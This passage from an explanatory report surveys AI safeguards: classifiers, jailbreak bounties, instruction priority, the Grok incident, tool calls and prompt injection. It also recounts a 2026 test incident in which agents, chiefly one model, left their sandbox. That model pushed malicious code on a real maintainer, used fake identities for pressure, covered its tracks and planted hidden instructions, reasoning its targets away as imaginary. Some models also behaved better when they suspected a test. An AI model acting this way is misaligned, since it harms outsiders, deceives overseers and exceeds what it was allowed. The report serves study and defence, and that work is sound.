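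On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse, trained with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of such images. It is free to approved organisations, and one of its signals indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Raising the old tool's threshold would also have reduced the flags but would probably have missed more abuse, so the new classifier must be better at ranking images by how likely they are to show abuse.

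Among early users, reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, another early user, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things on different traffic, so they can't be compared. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations that want the tool must be able to review and report flagged images. This requirement should mean that a human reviewer sees a false positive before the authorities do.

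OpenAI also published test results by race, which makers of such classifiers had not done before. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. This means the classifier missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often. A lower threshold would catch more of these images but also produce more false positives, and it wouldn't remove the cause of the gap. Nobody can tell how competing classifiers compare, because their makers publish no comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps elsewhere and praise OpenAI for revealing this one.

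On the same day, OpenAI added a warning to ChatGPT for people who try to find abusive material. The warning states the consequences and lists sources of help. ChatGPT also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have no list of known items to match, and the people asking may work hard to disguise their questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters of this kind that Anthropic built, mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so a method that keeps working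 is much more dangerous than one that works once.

The filters learn from a constitution, here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. This is not the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude's values. One example list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals, so the cleaning manager's question should pass.

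Training then takes several steps:

1. A model with no training in refusal writes many requests for each item on the lists, and harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples, and wraps some in known jailbreaks.
3. Another model invents new attacks, which join the training data.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations, to reduce false positives.
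5. They fine-tune one language model to check requests and another to check answers.

When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate fresh examples, with no need to collect real ones.

The answer filter estimates, after each token the model writes, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. A product can therefore show text as the model produces it. OpenAI's moderation API returns its scores only when the answer is complete, so if a customer displays the text earlier, users may see harmful content before the scores arrive.

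A stopped answer stays stopped, even if the next sentence would have made it look harmless. The researchers built this into the training. The filter's estimate after t tokens gradually becomes the highest it has given so far,

p(t) = max σ(z(τ)) for τ ≤ t

where z(τ) is the raw score after τ tokens and σ converts it to a probability. A harmless answer that briefly looks dangerous then counts as an error for the whole answer, so the filter learns to avoid such spikes.

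To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They knew how the system worked and had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no single report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

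Many of the better attempts exploited the grading instead of the filter. Attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out long answers that earned marks through their length. The researchers traced one report that seemed a complete success to a software fault, which let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and more varied training data. To set new thresholds for the request and answer filters, they tried many pairs and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on three sets of test conversations below fixed limits.

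The second system covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of 5,681 automated attacks, of kinds it hadn't been trained on, from 86% to under 5%. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones (0.38%), and refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The thousands of hours of human attacks and the 0.38% figure apply to different systems, though people often quote them together. Nobody in the invited test attacked the version with few refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. The fall from 44% therefore came from better training, a narrower subject and new thresholds.

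Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a tenth of the attackers' prompts. These succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal Claude. Adding the request filter cut the rate to 2%, and using both filters cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many attackers had changed their questions so much that even the model with no safety training gave no useful answer. People had written these prompts specifically to defeat safeguards, so the small drop from 16% to 14% doesn't show that safety training is nearly useless.

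The paper also estimates how much partial protection helps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes the steps are independent. An attacker who finds a method that works for one step will use it on the next, so the real chance could be much higher.

In a later public challenge, four of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons got past them on all eight, as Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records. Each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The answers they obtained contained about 30% less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's, though they had little reason to seek more detail once an answer had passed.

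Anthropic began using filters of this kind in May 2025. It warned that the production versions might be easier to beat than the versions people had attacked, because they were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives. It also expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting the filters.

### Reading the question with the answer

The first generation of filters checked requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. Such disguises also make the model less accurate. On a hard science test, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker might still find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

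Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This filter was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they built a two-stage version in which a smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. If the smaller classifier costs a third as much to run as the larger one, the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the cost of using the larger one for everything. The smaller classifier can produce many false positives without much harm, because a flag only leads to a second check.

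The final version starts with a probe, which takes even less computation. A probe is a simple formula that uses the millions of internal numbers the main model produces as it writes, which the product would normally ignore. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to give a harm score. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores.

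| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Results from Cunningham and colleagues. Cost is relative to the first system. A serious weakness is an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half of an unguarded model's detail.*

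The last system needs much less extra computation than the first. If the first added close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the last adds less than 1%. The evidence that it protects better is weaker, because it rests on so few successful attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

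Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

The probe is also useful because its mistakes differ from those of the separate classifiers. On the attackers' conversations, its scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This lowers ρ in the earlier calculation with two safeguards, so fewer harmful answers get past both. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

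In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and much effort. These systems also cover only weapons capable of mass casualties, so their results are little evidence of how well filters stop fraud or harassment.

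### Blocked while fixing one's own product

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which most users would never notice. But filters make more mistakes on subjects close to the forbidden ones, so the refusals are not spread evenly. If all of them fell on the 1% of requests that come from chemists and others in sensitive fields, one in 20 of those requests would be refused. In Jordan's test of Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 17.4% of harmless requests that were worded alarmingly.

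Security work is also close to a forbidden subject. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. On other occasions the engineer had wanted to check whether published attack code would work against the company's services. Claude suggested using an older model, which also resisted.

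Anthropic offers an exemption for such work, but the engineer objected to the conditions. Applicants have to wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any special arrangement that limits how long Anthropic keeps their data. Anthropic may still turn them down. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, to confirm the problem, help fix it and check the repair.

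This is one angry account, and it can't show how often such blocks happen or whether a filter or the model itself was responsible. It does show how a block can do harm, since a delay of several days matters when attackers already have the code. The engineer also argues that criminals use models without safeguards, so the filters hinder only honest people. That argument is persuasive for a flaw that GLM 5.3 can find, but weaker for attacks that only the strongest guarded models can carry out, because criminals have no equally good substitute for those models.

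Providers have responded mainly by making filters more precise and exempting users they have vetted. Anthropic said in 2025 that, when considering exemptions from its weapons filters, it examined an organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. These checks are easier for a university or a large security firm to pass than for a lone developer, who may have little evidence to offer beyond proof of identity.

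Each exemption also makes the exempt organisation's account more worth stealing. Anthropic pays outside companies to look for leaked API keys, and in particular for markets that sell keys from exempt organisations.

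## System prompts and plugins: what the application adds

A moderation filter only classifies text, while the system prompt changes what the model is likely to write and tools let its output trigger actions.

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including the system prompt. Given system prompt c and request r, a model m produces answer a with probability m(a|c,r), so changing c can change the answer even when the weights and the request stay the same. This makes the system prompt the quickest layer to fix, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began flattering people. But a prompt is also easy to get wrong, and the choice of prompt greatly affected the results in Litvak's phishing tests.

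Models follow system prompts because developers train them to. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples in which the answer follows the system prompt, and special markers separate the deployer's words from the user's. The trained model usually follows its prompt, but this isn't guaranteed. If the cleaning firm writes "never discuss medicines" in its prompt, answers about medicines become rare, but a persistent user may still get one. A deployer who needs certainty has to rely on ordinary software, for example by not connecting the assistant to the staff health records.

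### Whose instructions come first

The provider, the deployer and the user may want different things from the same conversation. OpenAI sets out whose instructions should take priority in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer and user. "Developer" here means the deployer, the company building on OpenAI's models.

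Some top-level rules are fixed. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, and no deployer can change that. Other top-level rules are defaults, such as the Model Spec's policy against abusing users. The user's own wishes rank above that policy, so the model should normally comply when someone asks to be roasted. Deployers can add their own restrictions within the fixed rules. The cleaning firm can restrict its assistant to cleaning, and the assistant should then politely decline if a worker asks for a love poem.

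Web pages, files and other material the model reads rank lowest in authority. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model in the 2025 version ignores instructions in this untrusted data by default. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model follows an explicit one over an implied one, and otherwise the later one.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The new version keeps the same order of authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it this way: OpenAI sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Anthropic's constitution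 for Claude uses much the same ranking, with Anthropic first, then deployers, then users. It also keeps a few protections for users that deployers can't remove. For instance, Claude should always point people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

These documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". One reason to expect this is that the model has to learn how to rank instructions. The provider's rules, the deployer's prompt, the user's message and the web page all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens, and no separate program decides which takes priority.

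### One question in three products

Suppose someone asks, "How much paracetamol is too much?" Paracetamol is a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose. The person asking might be a nurse, a parent with a feverish child, or someone thinking about suicide. The prompts and answers below are invented, but they show what the same weights could reasonably produce.

| Product | What the system prompt adds | A good answer | A bad mistake |
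|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's tool | Users are hospital doctors; give full figures and references | Treatment thresholds by weight, when to take blood, how to dose the antidote | Leaving out the figures |
| Children's tutor | Pupils are 9 to 12; keep to schoolwork | Ordinary medicines can be dangerous; tell an adult at once if anybody has taken too many | Giving amounts, or refusing and saying nothing about help |
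| No system prompt | Nothing | The daily limit on the packet, a warning about cold remedies that also contain paracetamol, where to get urgent help | Treating every asker as a doctor, or as a suicide risk |

The clinician's prompt is useful only if it's true. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask is at risk of self-harm when the hospital requires a staff login, compared with one in 100 on a public website. If the website copies the hospital's prompt, the model will give the same detailed answers there, but each will be 100 times as likely to reach someone at risk. The prompt supplies the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks, but only the deployer can check whether it's true.

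Users also supply context, but it has less authority. A pupil who tells the tutor "I'm a doctor" shouldn't get the answer the hospital's tool would give. A doctor who tells the clinician's tool that she has just swallowed 30 tablets should get an urgent reply that treats her as a patient, whatever the prompt assumes about its readers. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) treats requests for self-harm instructions as especially hard, because helping the user and preventing harm conflict. Under the spec, the model should obey deployers and users except in set categories that require a refusal or a safe completion.

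Without a system prompt, the model must infer who is asking. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 was more likely to answer without the claude.ai system prompt than with it.

### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of a company blaming instructions for a chatbot's behaviour is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. One version of Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

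At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares the input for the X version of Grok. xAI said the update accidentally restored instructions the company had stopped using. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The update also made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

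The update was live for 16 hours before xAI stopped Grok's public replies, though people could still talk to Grok privately. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a statement Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reproduces. Musk gave a rather different account. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post.

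Both accounts can be partly right, since m(a|c,r) depends on the weights as well as on c. The instructions help explain the timing of the posts, but not why a request to be blunt led to praise of Hitler. A model with firmer safety training would probably have been rude without going that far. We can't tell from the dates how much each contributed, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice within days, and switching off the replies would have ended the posts whatever their cause. A better test would be to give the same instructions and X posts to another company's model, and to give Grok the posts without the instructions. Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it collects had both probably played a role.

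A filter on Grok's outgoing posts could have helped in either case. It would work the same way whether the problem came from the prompt, the weights or somebody else's post, and a public reply can wait a second for a check.

### How a tool call works

When the cleaning manager asks for a list of dangerous mixtures and wants it emailed to staff, the model can write the list but can't send it. The product handles the email in these steps:

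1. The product puts descriptions of its tools into the text the model reads. For email, the description might give the tool's name, a sentence about what it does, and the details it needs: recipients, subject and message.
2. The model writes a call, which consists of the tool's name with those details filled in.
3. The product's software reads the call and checks it. It might reject any recipient outside the firm, or show the manager the draft and wait for approval.
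4. If the call passes, the software sends the email from the firm's account. The model needs no password.
5. The software adds the result, such as "sent to 40 addresses" or an error message, to the text the model reads.
6. The model writes another call or its final answer.

An agent is a product that repeats this loop many times to reach a goal, with little or no human input. The check in step 3 is the last chance to prevent an action. It can also enforce rules every time, because ordinary code can block emails to strangers no matter how the model came to write the address.

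Tools of this kind reached the general public with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. Early plugins came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram, and OpenAI supplied a web browser and a tool for running code. The maker of a plugin described its service in plain language, ChatGPT passed the description to the model, and the model chose when to call the plugin. Most plugins looked something up or prepared an order for the user to complete on another site.

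OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024, having already introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and links to outside services. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and data, and OpenAI adopted it the following year. A firm can now write one connector for its document store and use it with several providers' models. Connectors often have access to the user's own email, calendar and files, and agents such as Claude Code run commands on the user's own computer. Providers have rules for the outside companies that offer these tools, but the larger change since 2023 is that a single mistaken call can do more harm.

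### Better answers and bigger mistakes

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training. If a manufacturer changed the formula of a drain cleaner last month, the model may give the cleaning manager advice for the old formula. With a search tool, it can read the current safety sheet, and the manager can open the same page to check. A clinician's tool can look up the hospital's dosing guide. A model that runs code can use it to do arithmetic.

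Supplied text can make up for knowledge a model lacks, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. It can also mislead a model, as when Grok's replies got worse because an xAI update fed it other people's posts. So a search tool reduces errors only if its sources are better than the information the model already had, which is likely for a hospital's dosing guide and much less likely for a social network.

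Tools that act affect the sum for H differently, because they raise the harm h(r,a) of the same words. If the model leaves a dangerous combination off the list, a manager who reads the draft may notice. If the assistant has emailed the list, 40 cleaners already have the incomplete version. An assistant with the firm's payment card can order 400 bottles when the manager wanted 40, and one that can run code can delete the stock records while tidying them.

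Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose each call has a 0.5% chance of doing damage. Over 50 independent calls, the chance of at least one damaging call is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Asking for approval before every call would catch some of these, but a manager who has approved 49 harmless calls may not read the fiftieth carefully. It makes more sense to ask only before acts that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to outsiders.

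### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Search and email tools also bring in text written by strangers. Prompt injection is an attempt to control a model through instructions hidden in material it reads. A web page about bleach might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI assistant to send the firm's staff list to an outside address. The manager's request and the deployer's prompt are both harmless, so checking the request would not reveal the attack.

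Under OpenAI's order of authority, instructions on the page carry no authority. But the model has only been trained to ignore them, and sometimes it fails. The harm this causes depends on which tools the model can use. A chatbot that can only talk will give the manager an odd answer, while one that can read the staff list and send email may leak the list. Willison calls the dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft even if the injection succeeds.

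Models have become harder to fool. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best score of any model so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, where lower scores are better. But on Anthropic's wider tests of malicious attacks on agents, it performed only about as well as two earlier models.

A record low success rate for attacks may still be too high, because attackers can keep trying. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have succeeded about 38% of the time and a hundred more than 99%. So attacks probably almost always failed against some targets and succeeded quickly against others. These figures are a year old and shouldn't be read as rates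 for today's models. They also measure only deliberate attacks, and most web pages and emails contain none.

### The July 2026 test

An agent can also do something dangerous when nobody has asked it to. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British body behind the Zero Energy test, was comparing two simulated computer networks. It ran seven models 122 times in total and asked them to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents went onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

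The worst case began when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, submitted the code on the software-sharing site GitHub, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files containing malicious code and attempted prompt injection by planting hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

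None of the serious attempts succeeded. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it in an isolated environment. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped everything within about an hour. The investigation found that no real-world harm resulted, though the institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

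The researchers had set a legitimate exercise with no malicious user, but three conditions together made it dangerous. Mythos 5 was able to plan and carry out most of such an attack. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. The developers' cyber filters were also off, so that the test would show the models' full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company deploys these safeguards with general-release models such as Fable 5. Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the maintainer. The filters would probably have stopped it earlier, since they are designed to block this kind of activity, but nobody has rerun the incident to check.

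The instructions also mattered. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted network. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents left the permitted network in other runs where they had everything they needed.

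The three conditions weren't enough by themselves, either. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Some of those models may have been less capable, but the model's own tendencies must have played a part.

Measures aimed at bad users would not have helped here, because everyone with access was entitled to it. The institute changed its tools and supervision instead. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

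Anthropic had similar trouble with tests run by one of its own evaluation partners. It found four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The cyber safeguards were also off in these tests. Treating the targets as imaginary was more excusable in these cases because Claude's instructions were false.

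### What models answer and what they do

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than giving it tools and watching. The incident let researchers find out how far the answer can be trusted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the attack in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, an agent works partly from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue the task or stopped and asked it about the situation.

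After about four added facts, Mythos 5 replied more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even when given all 16 facts. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK reduced this to three of 25 samples. A deployer would normally put such an order in the system prompt, where it might work better.

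Every model in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that doing so would hurt real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the seven models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that its target was imaginary. For example, it reasoned that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons supported a conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and they call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had too little information about Mythos 5's training to test that.

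Earlier work, including MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment with a model that cheated on coding tasks, had found similar gaps. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when they act as agents in experimental scenarios. Deployers therefore need to retest a well-behaved chatbot after connecting it to email.

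To test whether the July attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, again with the cyber filters off. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
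| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

*Results from Järviniemi and colleagues. The reasons come from the models' written reasoning, and many runs contained a mixture.*

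The two zeros probably have different causes, since Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5, or GPT-5.5 itself in a product with better tools, might well go further.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may behave better when they recognise the kind of test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network. Its attacks were still outside its assigned task, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count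 such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has recognised the simulation. They point out that some models also mistake real deployments for simulations.

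## Usage policies: written rules, monitoring and access

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes the people who build or deploy an agent responsible for what it does, including through tools, browsers and connected systems. If the agent attacks an outsider in the middle of a task, they are responsible for the attack. The policy binds the customer but can't restrain the agent directly, so it changes what a product is used for only through what people do in response.

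### How a written rule changes use

Some people don't make a request because they know or guess that it's against the rules. In the sum for H, this lowers q(r), the number of times people make a request. The size of the effect is hard to measure because people who never try leave no conversation to count. Deterrence is probably strongest among the users who least need it. A firm that has built its product on the API could lose its business if it loses its account, while a scammer who loses one account can try to open another. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning under a different account, but it has to recognise them to enforce this.

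The written rules also shape the other layers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) gives examples from three developers. OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text in GPT-4's training data because it violated the company's usage policies. Meta's safety training for Llama 2 targeted risks that match the prohibited uses in the model's licence. When Anthropic measured needless refusals by Claude 3, it counted requests the model had wrongly treated as policy breaches. A change in the written rules can therefore change what later models answer, even for people who have never read the rules.

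A policy also gives the provider grounds to act against an account. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or ban them. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes a milder step, in which the company makes its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules and removes this control after a period with few or no violations. Triggering a filter is not in itself a violation under the policy, so a chemist whose harmless question about solvents sets off the weapons filter has not broken the rules.

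### Anthropic's policy of November 2026

The current version took effect on 12 November 2026 and has three parts. The universal standards, which apply to everyone, prohibit illegal activity and specific harms, including attacks on computer networks, weapons development, child exploitation, disinformation, surveillance and fraud. They also ban sexually explicit content.

Several of these bans depend on facts that the request may not show. People may look for security holes in a network if its owner has agreed, and may track someone's location if that person has agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model often lacks this information. A written rule can set the right conditions, but someone still has to find out whether a given user meets them.

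The high-risk requirements permit recommendations in 11 areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment, under certain conditions. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it or carries it out. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The cleaning manager's list of dangerous mixtures is general information, so these rules don't cover it. They would apply if the firm used Claude to assign cleaners' shifts, because the policy counts setting shifts, hours or pay as an employment decision.

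Some decisions need no human review if they go entirely in the person's favour and the law allows it. An insurer can let Claude approve full payment of a claim without review, but not a reduced payment. This exception makes sense if the main concern is harm to individuals, but it doesn't protect insurers from paying fraudulent claims.

New rules cover machines that act on Claude's output without human approval. If the cleaning firm connected Claude to a device that mixes concentrated chemicals, a qualified person would have to be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The device would also have to go into a safe state if it lost its connection. Limits on dose or temperature must come from the equipment or a controller that doesn't depend on the model. These limits serve the same purpose as the force limit on the care-home robot described by McDermid and colleagues, but here they are a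 condition of using the service.

The third part, the additional guidelines, requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It also sets extra rules for products used by children, for agents and for software in Anthropic's directories.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. State media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The old policy already banned this, but the rules were spread across four sections, and the new policy puts them in one place. The list of banned uses now includes planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers.

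Some of the changes go beyond clarification, and some loosen the rules. Under the 2025 version, the high-risk requirements applied only to output shown to consumers, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*. The new version drops that limit, so the requirements now cover an employer's internal screening of job applicants. It also no longer bans all personalised vote targeting by political campaigns, and it removes journalism from the high-risk list, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

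### OpenAI's rules and an open licence

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. The two companies agree on the gravest harms and differ on many other subjects.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content about adults | Explicit content banned | No general ban; sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content banned |
| Political campaigning | Banned if deceptive | Banned |
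| Gambling for real money | No specific rule | Banned |
| Police and criminal justice | Making or suggesting decisions banned; legal research allowed | Allowed after OpenAI's review and approval |
| Personal legal or medical advice | A qualified person must review it | A licensed professional must be suitably involved if the advice requires a licence |
| Training other models on outputs | Needs permission | Banned for substitutes for OpenAI's models, unless an agreement allows it |

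*Rules in the two companies' general policies in late November 2026. Individual contracts can differ.*

A campaign manager who wants leaflets would therefore have to choose Anthropic, but a writer of erotic fiction could not use it. This difference in policy has little to do with how capable or well trained the models are. It also limits what either policy can achieve alone, since a user whom one company turns away may find that another allows the same thing.

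OpenAI justifies its rule on training on safety grounds, saying that a model trained on another's outputs can pick up abilities without the safeguards that went with them. The concern is reasonable, but the rule applies even to a rival that plans to add better safeguards. Klyman observed in 2024 that developers use such policies to keep out competitors.

Developers who release open weights put their usage rules in the licence. The Llama 2 licence covers much the same subjects as the companies' policies, such as terrorism, human trafficking, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. By the time of Klyman's study, more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used that licence, so one developer's list of forbidden uses also covered models made by other people. But copying the list does not make it easier to enforce on a downloaded model.

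### The earlier picture

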